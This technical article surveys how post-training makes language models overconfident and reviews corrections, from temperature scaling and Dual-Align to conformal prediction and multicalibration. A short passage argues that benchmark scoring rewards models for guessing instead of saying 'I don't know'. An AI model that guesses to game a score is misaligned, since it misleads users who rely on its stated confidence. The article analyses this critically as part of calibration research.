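Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of these high-confidence errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong matters more to someone who acts only on those answers. That share rose less, because the post-trained models gave far more high-confidence answers and most were right. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 1,444 high-confidence answers to 5,592 after post-training, and the share that were wrong roughly quadrupled.

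Lower accuracy also accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If nearly all of the post-trained LLaMA's ECE is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 72%, compared with roughly 55% for the base model. The other ten points of the rise come from the drop in accuracy. That drop is surprising, since all six post-trained models in the MMLU comparison were more accurate than their base versions. The prompts may partly explain it, because those for the base models began with a few example questions and answers.

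Sampling repeated answers did little to help detect post-trained models' errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got wrong with high confidence, and the model repeated the same wrong answer for 68% of these questions. Disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, for post-trained ones.

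### The chat format and the model's "own" answers

Post-trained models normally run inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, so their overconfidence could come from the changed weights or from the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the two effects separately by also running the post-trained models without the template. On average, the new weights raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7.

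Huang and colleagues also conclude that the weights account for most of the problem, but their own counts mostly point the other way. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 high-confidence errors as a base model, 108 after post-training without the template, and 637 with it. The weights alone therefore produced only about 15% of the increase. Their share was about a third for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. (These counts also differ from the ones behind the table above, even for the same models, so the exact multiples deserve little trust.)

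One possible reason for the disagreement is that a template has little effect on a single-letter answer but can change how a model phrases a free answer. A model that writes a full sentence adds predictable words, which raise the geometric mean.

The format also makes models more confident in answers presented as their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence in words. This happened even though models are known for agreeing with their users. The answers included options the model would not have chosen, so the label on the message was enough to produce the effect.

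### Why the training objective matters

Suppose the evidence leaves two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. If p is the probability of the first answer, the expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

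which is highest at p = 1. The model does best by always giving the likelier answer, and its probabilities then no longer reflect the doubt. In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model, so the effect is usually less extreme.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar tendency. Its loss keeps falling as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, so it has no minimum at the true probability. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, still uses log loss. As this difference predicts, Nakkiran and colleagues found that, within one Mistral line, the base model and the model with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

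If the objective is the cause, more supervised fine-tuning might repair the damage. Xie and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. For maths and trivia, they used the model's own correct answers as training examples, because training on the original solutions to one set of maths problems had lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%.

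| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| More reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

So post-training doesn't have to leave a model overconfident. But the training and the tests used the same seven tasks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to others. The experiment is also weak evidence against reinforcement learning and DPO. The abstract claims that both made confidence less reliable, yet both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the harm may have occurred before the comparison started.

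### One temperature, and where it stops working

A developer who can see the probabilities of the answer letters can fit a single temperature to them, as for an image classifier. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B.

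Correction is harder because people use one language model for many tasks. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, correcting them once with data of the same kind and once with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table gives ECE. Bilevel training is their own method, explained below.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, same kind of data | Temperature, other data | Bilevel, same kind of data | Bilevel, other data |
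|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

A single temperature worked well on all four models with matching data, but with other data it did worse than no correction on two of them.

One response is to predict the temperature. Thermometer (2024) trains a small auxiliary network on labelled examples from several tasks. For a new task, the network takes the language model's hidden states (its internal lists of numbers) on unlabelled questions and outputs one temperature. Adaptive temperature scaling (also 2024) predicts a separate temperature for every token. Both methods avoid labelling the new task but require access to the model's internals. They also rely on the link between hidden states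 and overconfidence being the same on the new task as on the old ones. Luo and colleagues consider calibrators that use hidden states to be the methods most similar to their own.

### Using the base model as a reference

If the base model is calibrated and its post-trained version isn't, a developer can correct the post-trained model without labels by fitting a temperature that brings its probabilities close to the base model's. Suppose that on a question with two options, the base model gives the first option a probability of 0.70 and the post-trained model gives it 0.95. A temperature of about 3.5 lowers the 0.95 to 0.70. The developer can fit a single temperature over many unlabelled questions.

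Fitting the post-trained model's temperature to match the base model's probabilities goes wrong where the two models disagree. If the base model gives 0.70 to the second of two options while the post-trained model gives 0.95 to the first, no temperature can reverse the order. The closest match is 0.50 each, at an infinitely high temperature, so every such question pushes the fitted temperature up. The post-trained model may well be right on these questions, so the higher temperature makes it underconfident. Disagreement-aware alignment therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

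Dual-Align, the method of Luo and colleagues, also uses the questions on which the models disagree:

1. For each question, turn the hidden state after every layer into provisional probabilities for the answer options, in both models.
2. Find the layer at which the difference between the two models' probabilities jumps the most, and call the size of the jump Δ.
3. From that layer on, measure how evenly the score of each model's chosen answer is spread over the layers. Luo and colleagues use an entropy for this, and it tends to be abnormally low in overconfident models.
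4. Choose the temperature that minimises the average of (1 − Δ) · (mismatch in final probabilities) + Δ · (squared difference in the entropies).

A question on which the models sharply disagree therefore affects the fit mainly through the entropies. The fit still produces a single temperature, and the developer no longer needs the base model afterward.

On MMLU, Dual-Align reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for disagreement-aware alignment. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.052 and 0.168, and Dual-Align did as well as a temperature fitted with labels. Dual-Align may not need all its parts, since starting at a fixed layer three quarters of the way through the network gave almost the same result as finding the starting layer for each question.

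Both methods depend on the base model being calibrated on the task. Base models often are calibrated on MMLU, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.103 there for Gemma's base version. Developers of closed models also rarely publish the base versions, so outsiders can't use either method on those models.

### Changing the model itself

Jin and colleagues suspect that no single temperature can suit a given model on every task, and that it is better to change the model until one correction does. They use bilevel optimisation, which tunes one set of numbers on the condition that a second set stays optimal:

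1. Give every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and intercept, as in vector scaling.
2. Fine-tune the model's weights to minimise log loss on labelled examples, with those temperatures and intercepts applied.
3. Adjust the temperatures and intercepts to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which needs no labels.

The method takes a few trial steps of fine-tuning and records how much the loss still falls, because solving this exactly would require second derivatives of the loss for billions of weights. It then updates everything together, raising the entropy while keeping that drop in loss small.

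Raising entropy keeps lowering a model's confidence even after it matches accuracy, and only the log loss in step 2 counteracts this. The method therefore suits overconfident models, though it can lower even their confidence too much. After training on Alpaca, it had the lowest ECE on three of the four models, but Mistral's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. With matching data, a single temperature gave a lower ECE on all four models without changing accuracy, although bilevel training raised accuracy by one to three points. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

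The method did somewhat better on free-form answers. Jin and colleagues trained on one collection of factual questions, tested on another, and measured confidence by agreement. Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067, and most of the gain came from Vicuna and Mistral.

The ownership bias suggests a much easier correction: present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the confidence signal. With stated percentages, ECE fell by 0.315 for Gemma 3 27B but by only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B.

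| Correction | Labels needed | Access needed | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Some from the same task | Answer probabilities | 0.108 → 0.015 (Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU) |
| Disagreement-aware alignment | None | Probabilities of both versions | 0.108 → 0.078 (same test) |
| Dual-Align | None | Internals of both versions | 0.108 → 0.029 (same test) |
| Answer shown as the user's | None | Prompt only, for stated confidence | Lower by 0.18 for stated percentages (six models, MMLU) |
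| Supervised fine-tuning | Many from the same tasks | Weights | 0.163 → 0.034 (Qwen3-4B, seven tasks) |
| Bilevel training | Many, possibly from other tasks | Weights | 0.178 → 0.105 (Llama-3.1, trained on other data) |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable. They suggest that a developer who can label some questions from the task should start by fitting a single temperature, and that Dual-Align is a reasonable substitute when there are no labels and the base model is public.

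### Does calibration affect which model people choose?

Model developers give their customers little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine reports from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and note that GPT-4's report did include calibration results, though later releases didn't follow its example. The omission is hard to excuse on practical grounds, because most of the benchmarks in the nine reports already mark each answer right or wrong, and developers would only need to add a confidence for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

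According to one argument, current scoring makes the problem worse. Most benchmarks give zero points for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores better on average by guessing. Developers who select models on these scores will tend to favour those that guess.

One independent comparison covers commercial models, though none is its developer's newest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a percentage confidence with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The table shows seven of the models.

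| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially". Their full results support a weaker claim. Over all 15 models, the Spearman correlation between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by Brier score is 0.91, and with the ranking by ECE it is 0.81. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is level with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score and comes sixth on ECE. Part of the first correlation is built in, since the Brier score also rewards a model for being right.

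The differences among the best models may also be mostly noise. With 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.04 or 0.05 by chance, not far below the best models' 0.07. The single human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.053.

Five models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. A random guesser has the advantage of being predictably wrong, so a fairer comparison is with a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right 67.3% of the time. It scored 0.191, better than the 0.220 it would have scored by always stating 67.3%, so its stated percentages were informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 against 0.247 for its constant, so its users would have done much better to ignore its stated percentages.

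Calibration is most useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy. GPT-5 Low and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about equally often, but Opus 4.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly twice as high. This is a reason to prefer GPT-5 Low for someone who will use the stated percentages without adjusting them.

Anyone who plans to recalibrate the models should compare them afterwards, as with any other candidates. Before correction, Opus 4.5 had a slightly worse Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the average gap in each confidence bin lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.02 for Opus 4.5 and 0.009 for Sonnet 4.6. This could reverse their order, but with so few questions, the correction would need to be tested on new ones.

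## How should a system act on its uncertainty estimates?

A probability matters once it changes what someone does, such as blocking a payment or asking a doctor to look at an X-ray. Given accurate probabilities, the best action depends only on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose that missing a fraudulent payment costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, ignoring it costs 9p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when 1 − p < 9p, so the system should flag every payment with p above 0.1. The general rule, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it, is

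threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

Here is an invented model that understates the risk of every payment.

| Payments | Stated probability | Share that are fraud | Cost of each if ignored | Cost of each if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
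| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the system flags only the last 100 payments, and its mistakes cost 681 in total. With accurate probabilities, it would also flag the middle 300, reducing the total to 531. The last group has the largest calibration error, 20 percentage points, but this adds no cost because the system flags those payments either way.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this loss. If miscalibration puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, the average loss is the sum of the two costs times the distance between the true share and the threshold. Otherwise the loss is zero. For each of the 300 payments, the average loss is 10 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.5. In tests on hate-speech detection with six pretrained models, 14 data sets and 11 thresholds, the formula explained 88% of the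 variation in how much isotonic regression improved the decisions. ECE and three similar measures explained very little of it.

Lowering the threshold on the raw scores to 0.03 would recover the 150 without recalibration, because it would flag the same 400 payments as accurate probabilities would. A strictly increasing calibrator keeps the scores in order, so for any threshold on the calibrated scores, some threshold on the raw scores selects the same payments. Such a calibrator helps a system whose threshold stays at 0.1, but it doesn't help a developer who retunes the threshold on labelled examples.

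The tuned threshold is right only for the costs and class frequencies it was tuned for. If the costs change, the owner of a calibrated model can calculate a new threshold from the formula (0.2 if a miss costs 4 instead of 9). Silva Filho and colleagues give a similar rule for a change in class frequencies. Under their rule, a model trained on equal classes needs a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5 if positives are four times as common as negatives in deployment. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a classifier optimised for one threshold may be very unreliable at others.

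### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs a, the system should answer when its confidence is above 1 − a. (The language-model judges whose decisions got worse after Platt scaling followed this rule, with a = 0.5.)

Often nobody can put a price on abstaining, but there is a maximum acceptable error rate. The developer can then use a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the answered cases (the risk) for each share of cases answered (the coverage). Suppose 1,000 held-out examples give these results:

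| Answer if confidence is at least | Answered | Wrong | Risk | Upper 95% limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Suppose the system may be wrong on at most 5% of the cases it answers. A cut-off of 0.80 just meets this limit on the held-out data, but the measured risk is subject to chance, and the true risk could plausibly be 6.5%. A safer procedure is to fix a list of cut-offs in advance, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop when the upper confidence limit on the risk exceeds 5%. The developer then uses the last cut-off that passed, which here is 0.90, and can be 95% sure that the true risk is within the limit, as long as the deployed data resemble the held-out data. This procedure needs at least 59 answered examples, even if the system makes no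 errors on them.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can abstain well and still state badly calibrated probabilities for the cases it answers. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, work on that problem. They train a small network, the rejector, to decide from the model's internal features which inputs to accept, and they fit the temperature at the same time. The rejector gives each input a number r between 0 and 1, and the training loss is

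Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ rᵢ + λ(β − average r)²

where ℓᵢ is the log loss of the confidence for a right or wrong answer, β is the share of inputs to accept and λ sets how strictly the fit must keep to that share. To deploy the system, the developer picks the cut-off on r that accepts a share β of unlabelled target inputs.

Fitting the rejector and the temperature together matters because a rejector trained first relies on uncorrected confidences. It may reject inputs whose confidences a temperature could have corrected and keep outliers that need a different temperature. Zollo and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with outliers, the joint fit can reach a calibration error of zero, while neither rejection nor temperature scaling can do so alone, nor can fitting one after the other.

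With calibration data like the test data, the joint fit beat every ordinary recalibrator in seven of eight comparisons on ImageNet and tissue slides. They also tested it on shifted data, using microscope images of cells from new batches of experiments and artificially damaged CIFAR-100 photographs. These are averages over acceptance rates from 50 to 100%:

| Method | Cells: ECE | Cells: accuracy | Photographs: ECE | Photographs: accuracy |
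|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, no rejection | 0.055 | 27% | 0.041 | 44% |
| Temperature, reject the least confident | 0.071 | 35% | 0.048 | 55% |
| Temperature, then rejector | 0.036 | 22% | 0.030 | 51% |
| Temperature and rejector together | 0.039 | 22% | 0.026 | 50% |

Rejecting the least confident answers gave the best accuracy and the worst calibration on both tasks. On the cell images, the trained rejector tended to reject confident answers that were more often right, which makes sense only if the user needs well-calibrated probabilities more than correct answers. The joint fit did slightly worse than the two-step fit on these images, probably because the shift changed the best temperature for the accepted inputs, as Zollo and colleagues suggest.

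### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, trace to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, outputs a set of classes instead of a single one. The split version works with any finished model:

1. For each of n calibration examples, compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class.
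2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where α is the acceptable chance of missing the true class and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new input, compute the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and put every class with a score up to the cut-off into the set.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.17. A photograph with probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.13 for dog and 0.07 for fox gets the set {cat}. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the set contains all three classes.

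The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true class) ≥ 1 − α

In this literature, "coverage" means that probability, not the share of cases a system answers. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order they could arrive in is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The proof assumes there are no ties among the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case's true class. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the set contains the true class with probability 90/100. In general, with n calibration scores and no ties, coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target.

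This argument doesn't require the model to be calibrated or even accurate. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger and less useful.

The 90% coverage is an average over inputs. If two thirds of the photographs are sharp and their sets contain the true class 97% of the time, the sets for the blurred third may contain it only 76% of the time. No method can fix this completely without assumptions about the data. For numerical outcomes, Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals with infinite expected length.

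The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage of a single developer's cut-off has a standard deviation of about three percentage points and has only about a 54% chance of being at least 90%. Using the 95th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 90th raises that chance to about 97%, but makes the prediction sets larger.

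Acting whenever a prediction set contains a single class can produce an error rate above 10%, even if the sets miss the true class only 10% of the time overall. Suppose half the sets contain one class and the other half contain every class. The full sets always include the true class, so all the misses fall on the single-class sets, which are wrong 20% of the time. Someone who needs to limit the error rate of the answers should set that limit with a risk–coverage curve.

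### Conformal sets when the data change

A shift in the test data breaks exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it in 90.2% of ordinary test cases, but in 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test cases to make some kinds more common.

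Under covariate shift, the importance weights used earlier to refit calibrators can restore the guarantee. Each calibration score is weighted by w(x), and the new input's weight is assigned to an infinite score. The cut-off is the smallest calibration score for which the scores at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. For example, 66 sharp photographs with a weight of 1/2 and 33 blurred ones with a weight of 2 have a combined weight of 99. A new blurred photograph brings the total to 101, so the scores up to the cut-off must have a combined weight of at least 90.9. If hard inputs are more common in the target, the cut-off rises and the sets grow. A new input with a weight of 12 would make up more than a tenth of the total, so no finite cut-off would reach 90% and its set would contain every class.

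With the true weights, coverage on the wing data returned to 90.8%, but it varied more between random splits because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

Developers normally have to estimate the weights, which loses the exact guarantee. The sets then have 90% coverage for the target that the estimated weights imply, which may not be the real one. If the two targets can differ by up to d in the probability of any event, coverage on the real target is only guaranteed to be at least 90% − d, and nobody knows d exactly. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, but that test was easy because each example had only five measurements and the logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift. *KMM-CP* (2026) points out that the method also needs the same overlap between source and target as weighted calibration.

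Other work relaxes some of these requirements. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses class weights in the same way to handle label shift. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers any shift whose weights belong to a family the developer chooses in advance, even if the labels change too, but that family has to contain the real shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee, for the calibration set at hand instead of an average over calibration sets, and extends the analysis to estimated weights.

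Coverage can drop substantially even when the new data closely resemble the old. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 classifiers on two newly collected test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, with a target coverage of 80%.

| Source of the cut-off | Coverage, 10.1 | Average set size | Coverage, 10.2 | Average set size |
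|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 66.2% | 0.89 | 63.9% | 0.89 |
| The model's own answers on target images | 62.5% | 0.80 | 60.5% | 0.81 |
| The paper's method, without target labels | 91.8% | 2.32 | 87.9% | 2.14 |
| 1,000 target labels | 80.1% | 1.35 | 79.4% | 1.48 |

Treating the model's own answers as labels predictably made the results worse, because it assumes that the model is never wrong. The paper's method exceeded the 80% target on both test sets, but its prediction sets were much larger. Of two other methods that don't use target labels, one fell short of 80% and the other gave prediction sets of nearly four classes. Only the cut-off chosen using target labels came close to 80%.

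Conformal prediction can be adapted to shifts that only change the mix of known sources. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) varied the mix of 26 domains in the test data. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixes, and a cut-off chosen for the worst case covered far more than necessary. The paper's three adaptive methods met the target for every mix.

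### Calibration within groups

A recalibrated model can still be wrong about groups of cases that share a score. For example, the 300 payments with a true fraud rate of 0.15 might be half domestic, with a rate of 0.02, and half foreign, with a rate of 0.28. A perfectly recalibrated system flags them all, at an average cost of 0.85. Ignoring the domestic payments would cost 0.18 each and flagging the foreign ones would cost 0.72 each, for an average of 0.45. This would save 120 in total, nearly as much as recalibration did, but no function of the score alone can separate the two groups.

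Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination, requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. In the version that Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use in *MCGrad*, a model f is multicalibrated up to α if

|E[h(x) · g(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α

for every group h and every range of scores g. Here h is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and g is 1 for scores in the range and 0 for all others. The average runs over all cases, so a large error in a tiny group barely counts. The full definition therefore lets the limit depend on the group.

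The standard correction is a loop:

1. On held-out data, compute the average of y − f(x) for each combination of group and score range.
2. Pick a combination where this gap is too large.
3. Add the gap to every prediction in that combination.
4. Repeat until no large gap is left.

Suppose the model gives every payment a score of 0.25, and the groups are foreign payments and large payments. A quarter of the payments are both foreign and large, a quarter are only foreign, a quarter are only large, and a quarter are neither. The true rates are 0.5 for payments that are both, 0.2 for those that are only one of the two, and 0.1 for the rest. Foreign payments average 0.35, so the loop raises their scores to 0.35. Among payments with this new score, the large ones have a true rate of 0.5, so the loop raises them to 0.5. The small foreign payments are still at 0.35, which is too high, and a later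 pass lowers them to 0.2.

The loop always ends. Adding a gap d to a share s of the predictions lowers the Brier score by at least s · d². If every correction covers at least 5% of cases and a gap of at least 0.1, each one lowers the score by at least 0.0005. The score lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections. To handle new cases, the developer saves the corrections as a list and applies them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

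The loop can easily fit noise because there are so many possible corrections. Under the usual theoretical guarantee, halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many examples.

### Does correcting groups beat ordinary calibration?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image data sets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. They judged each model by its calibration error in the worst group. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms did not improve on ordinary training. Models that were calibrated overall tended to be calibrated within groups too. The algorithms helped with models that started out badly calibrated and with large image and language models, where more data were available. Their results depended heavily on their settings,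 and Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well with no settings to tune.

Tax and colleagues are much more positive. Their method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, doesn't need a list of groups. It trains boosted decision trees on the input features and the model's prediction, feeds the corrected prediction into the next round, and stops when log loss on held-out data no longer falls. On 11 tabular data sets, it cut multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

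The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On the 11 data sets, Tax and colleagues corrected a logistic regression, which can't represent most interactions between features, so it left more to fix than Hansen and colleagues' neural networks did. The trees also add a new predictor to the old one. On one live model, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures ranking, rose by 33%, while the Brier score improved by less than 0.5%. Platt scaling can't improve a ranking, so part of the trees' advantage comes from extra modelling rather than calibration. Most of Tax's team work for Meta, although they have released the code.

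Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hate-speech decisions. None of the four other recalibration methods beat isotonic regression, but methods that also used the input, such as fine-tuning the last layer, did. A correction within regions of the input space took little compute but gave a smaller gain.

Group calibration should also give some protection under shift, since a model calibrated separately on sharp and blurred photographs can stay calibrated when the mix of the two changes. It isn't protected if its accuracy on blurred photographs falls. Some of this risk appeared at Meta, where the group correction lowered ECE for 86% of 120 production models but raised it by about 8% or more for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in how engineers had specified the data, including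 training and test sets that clearly came from different populations.
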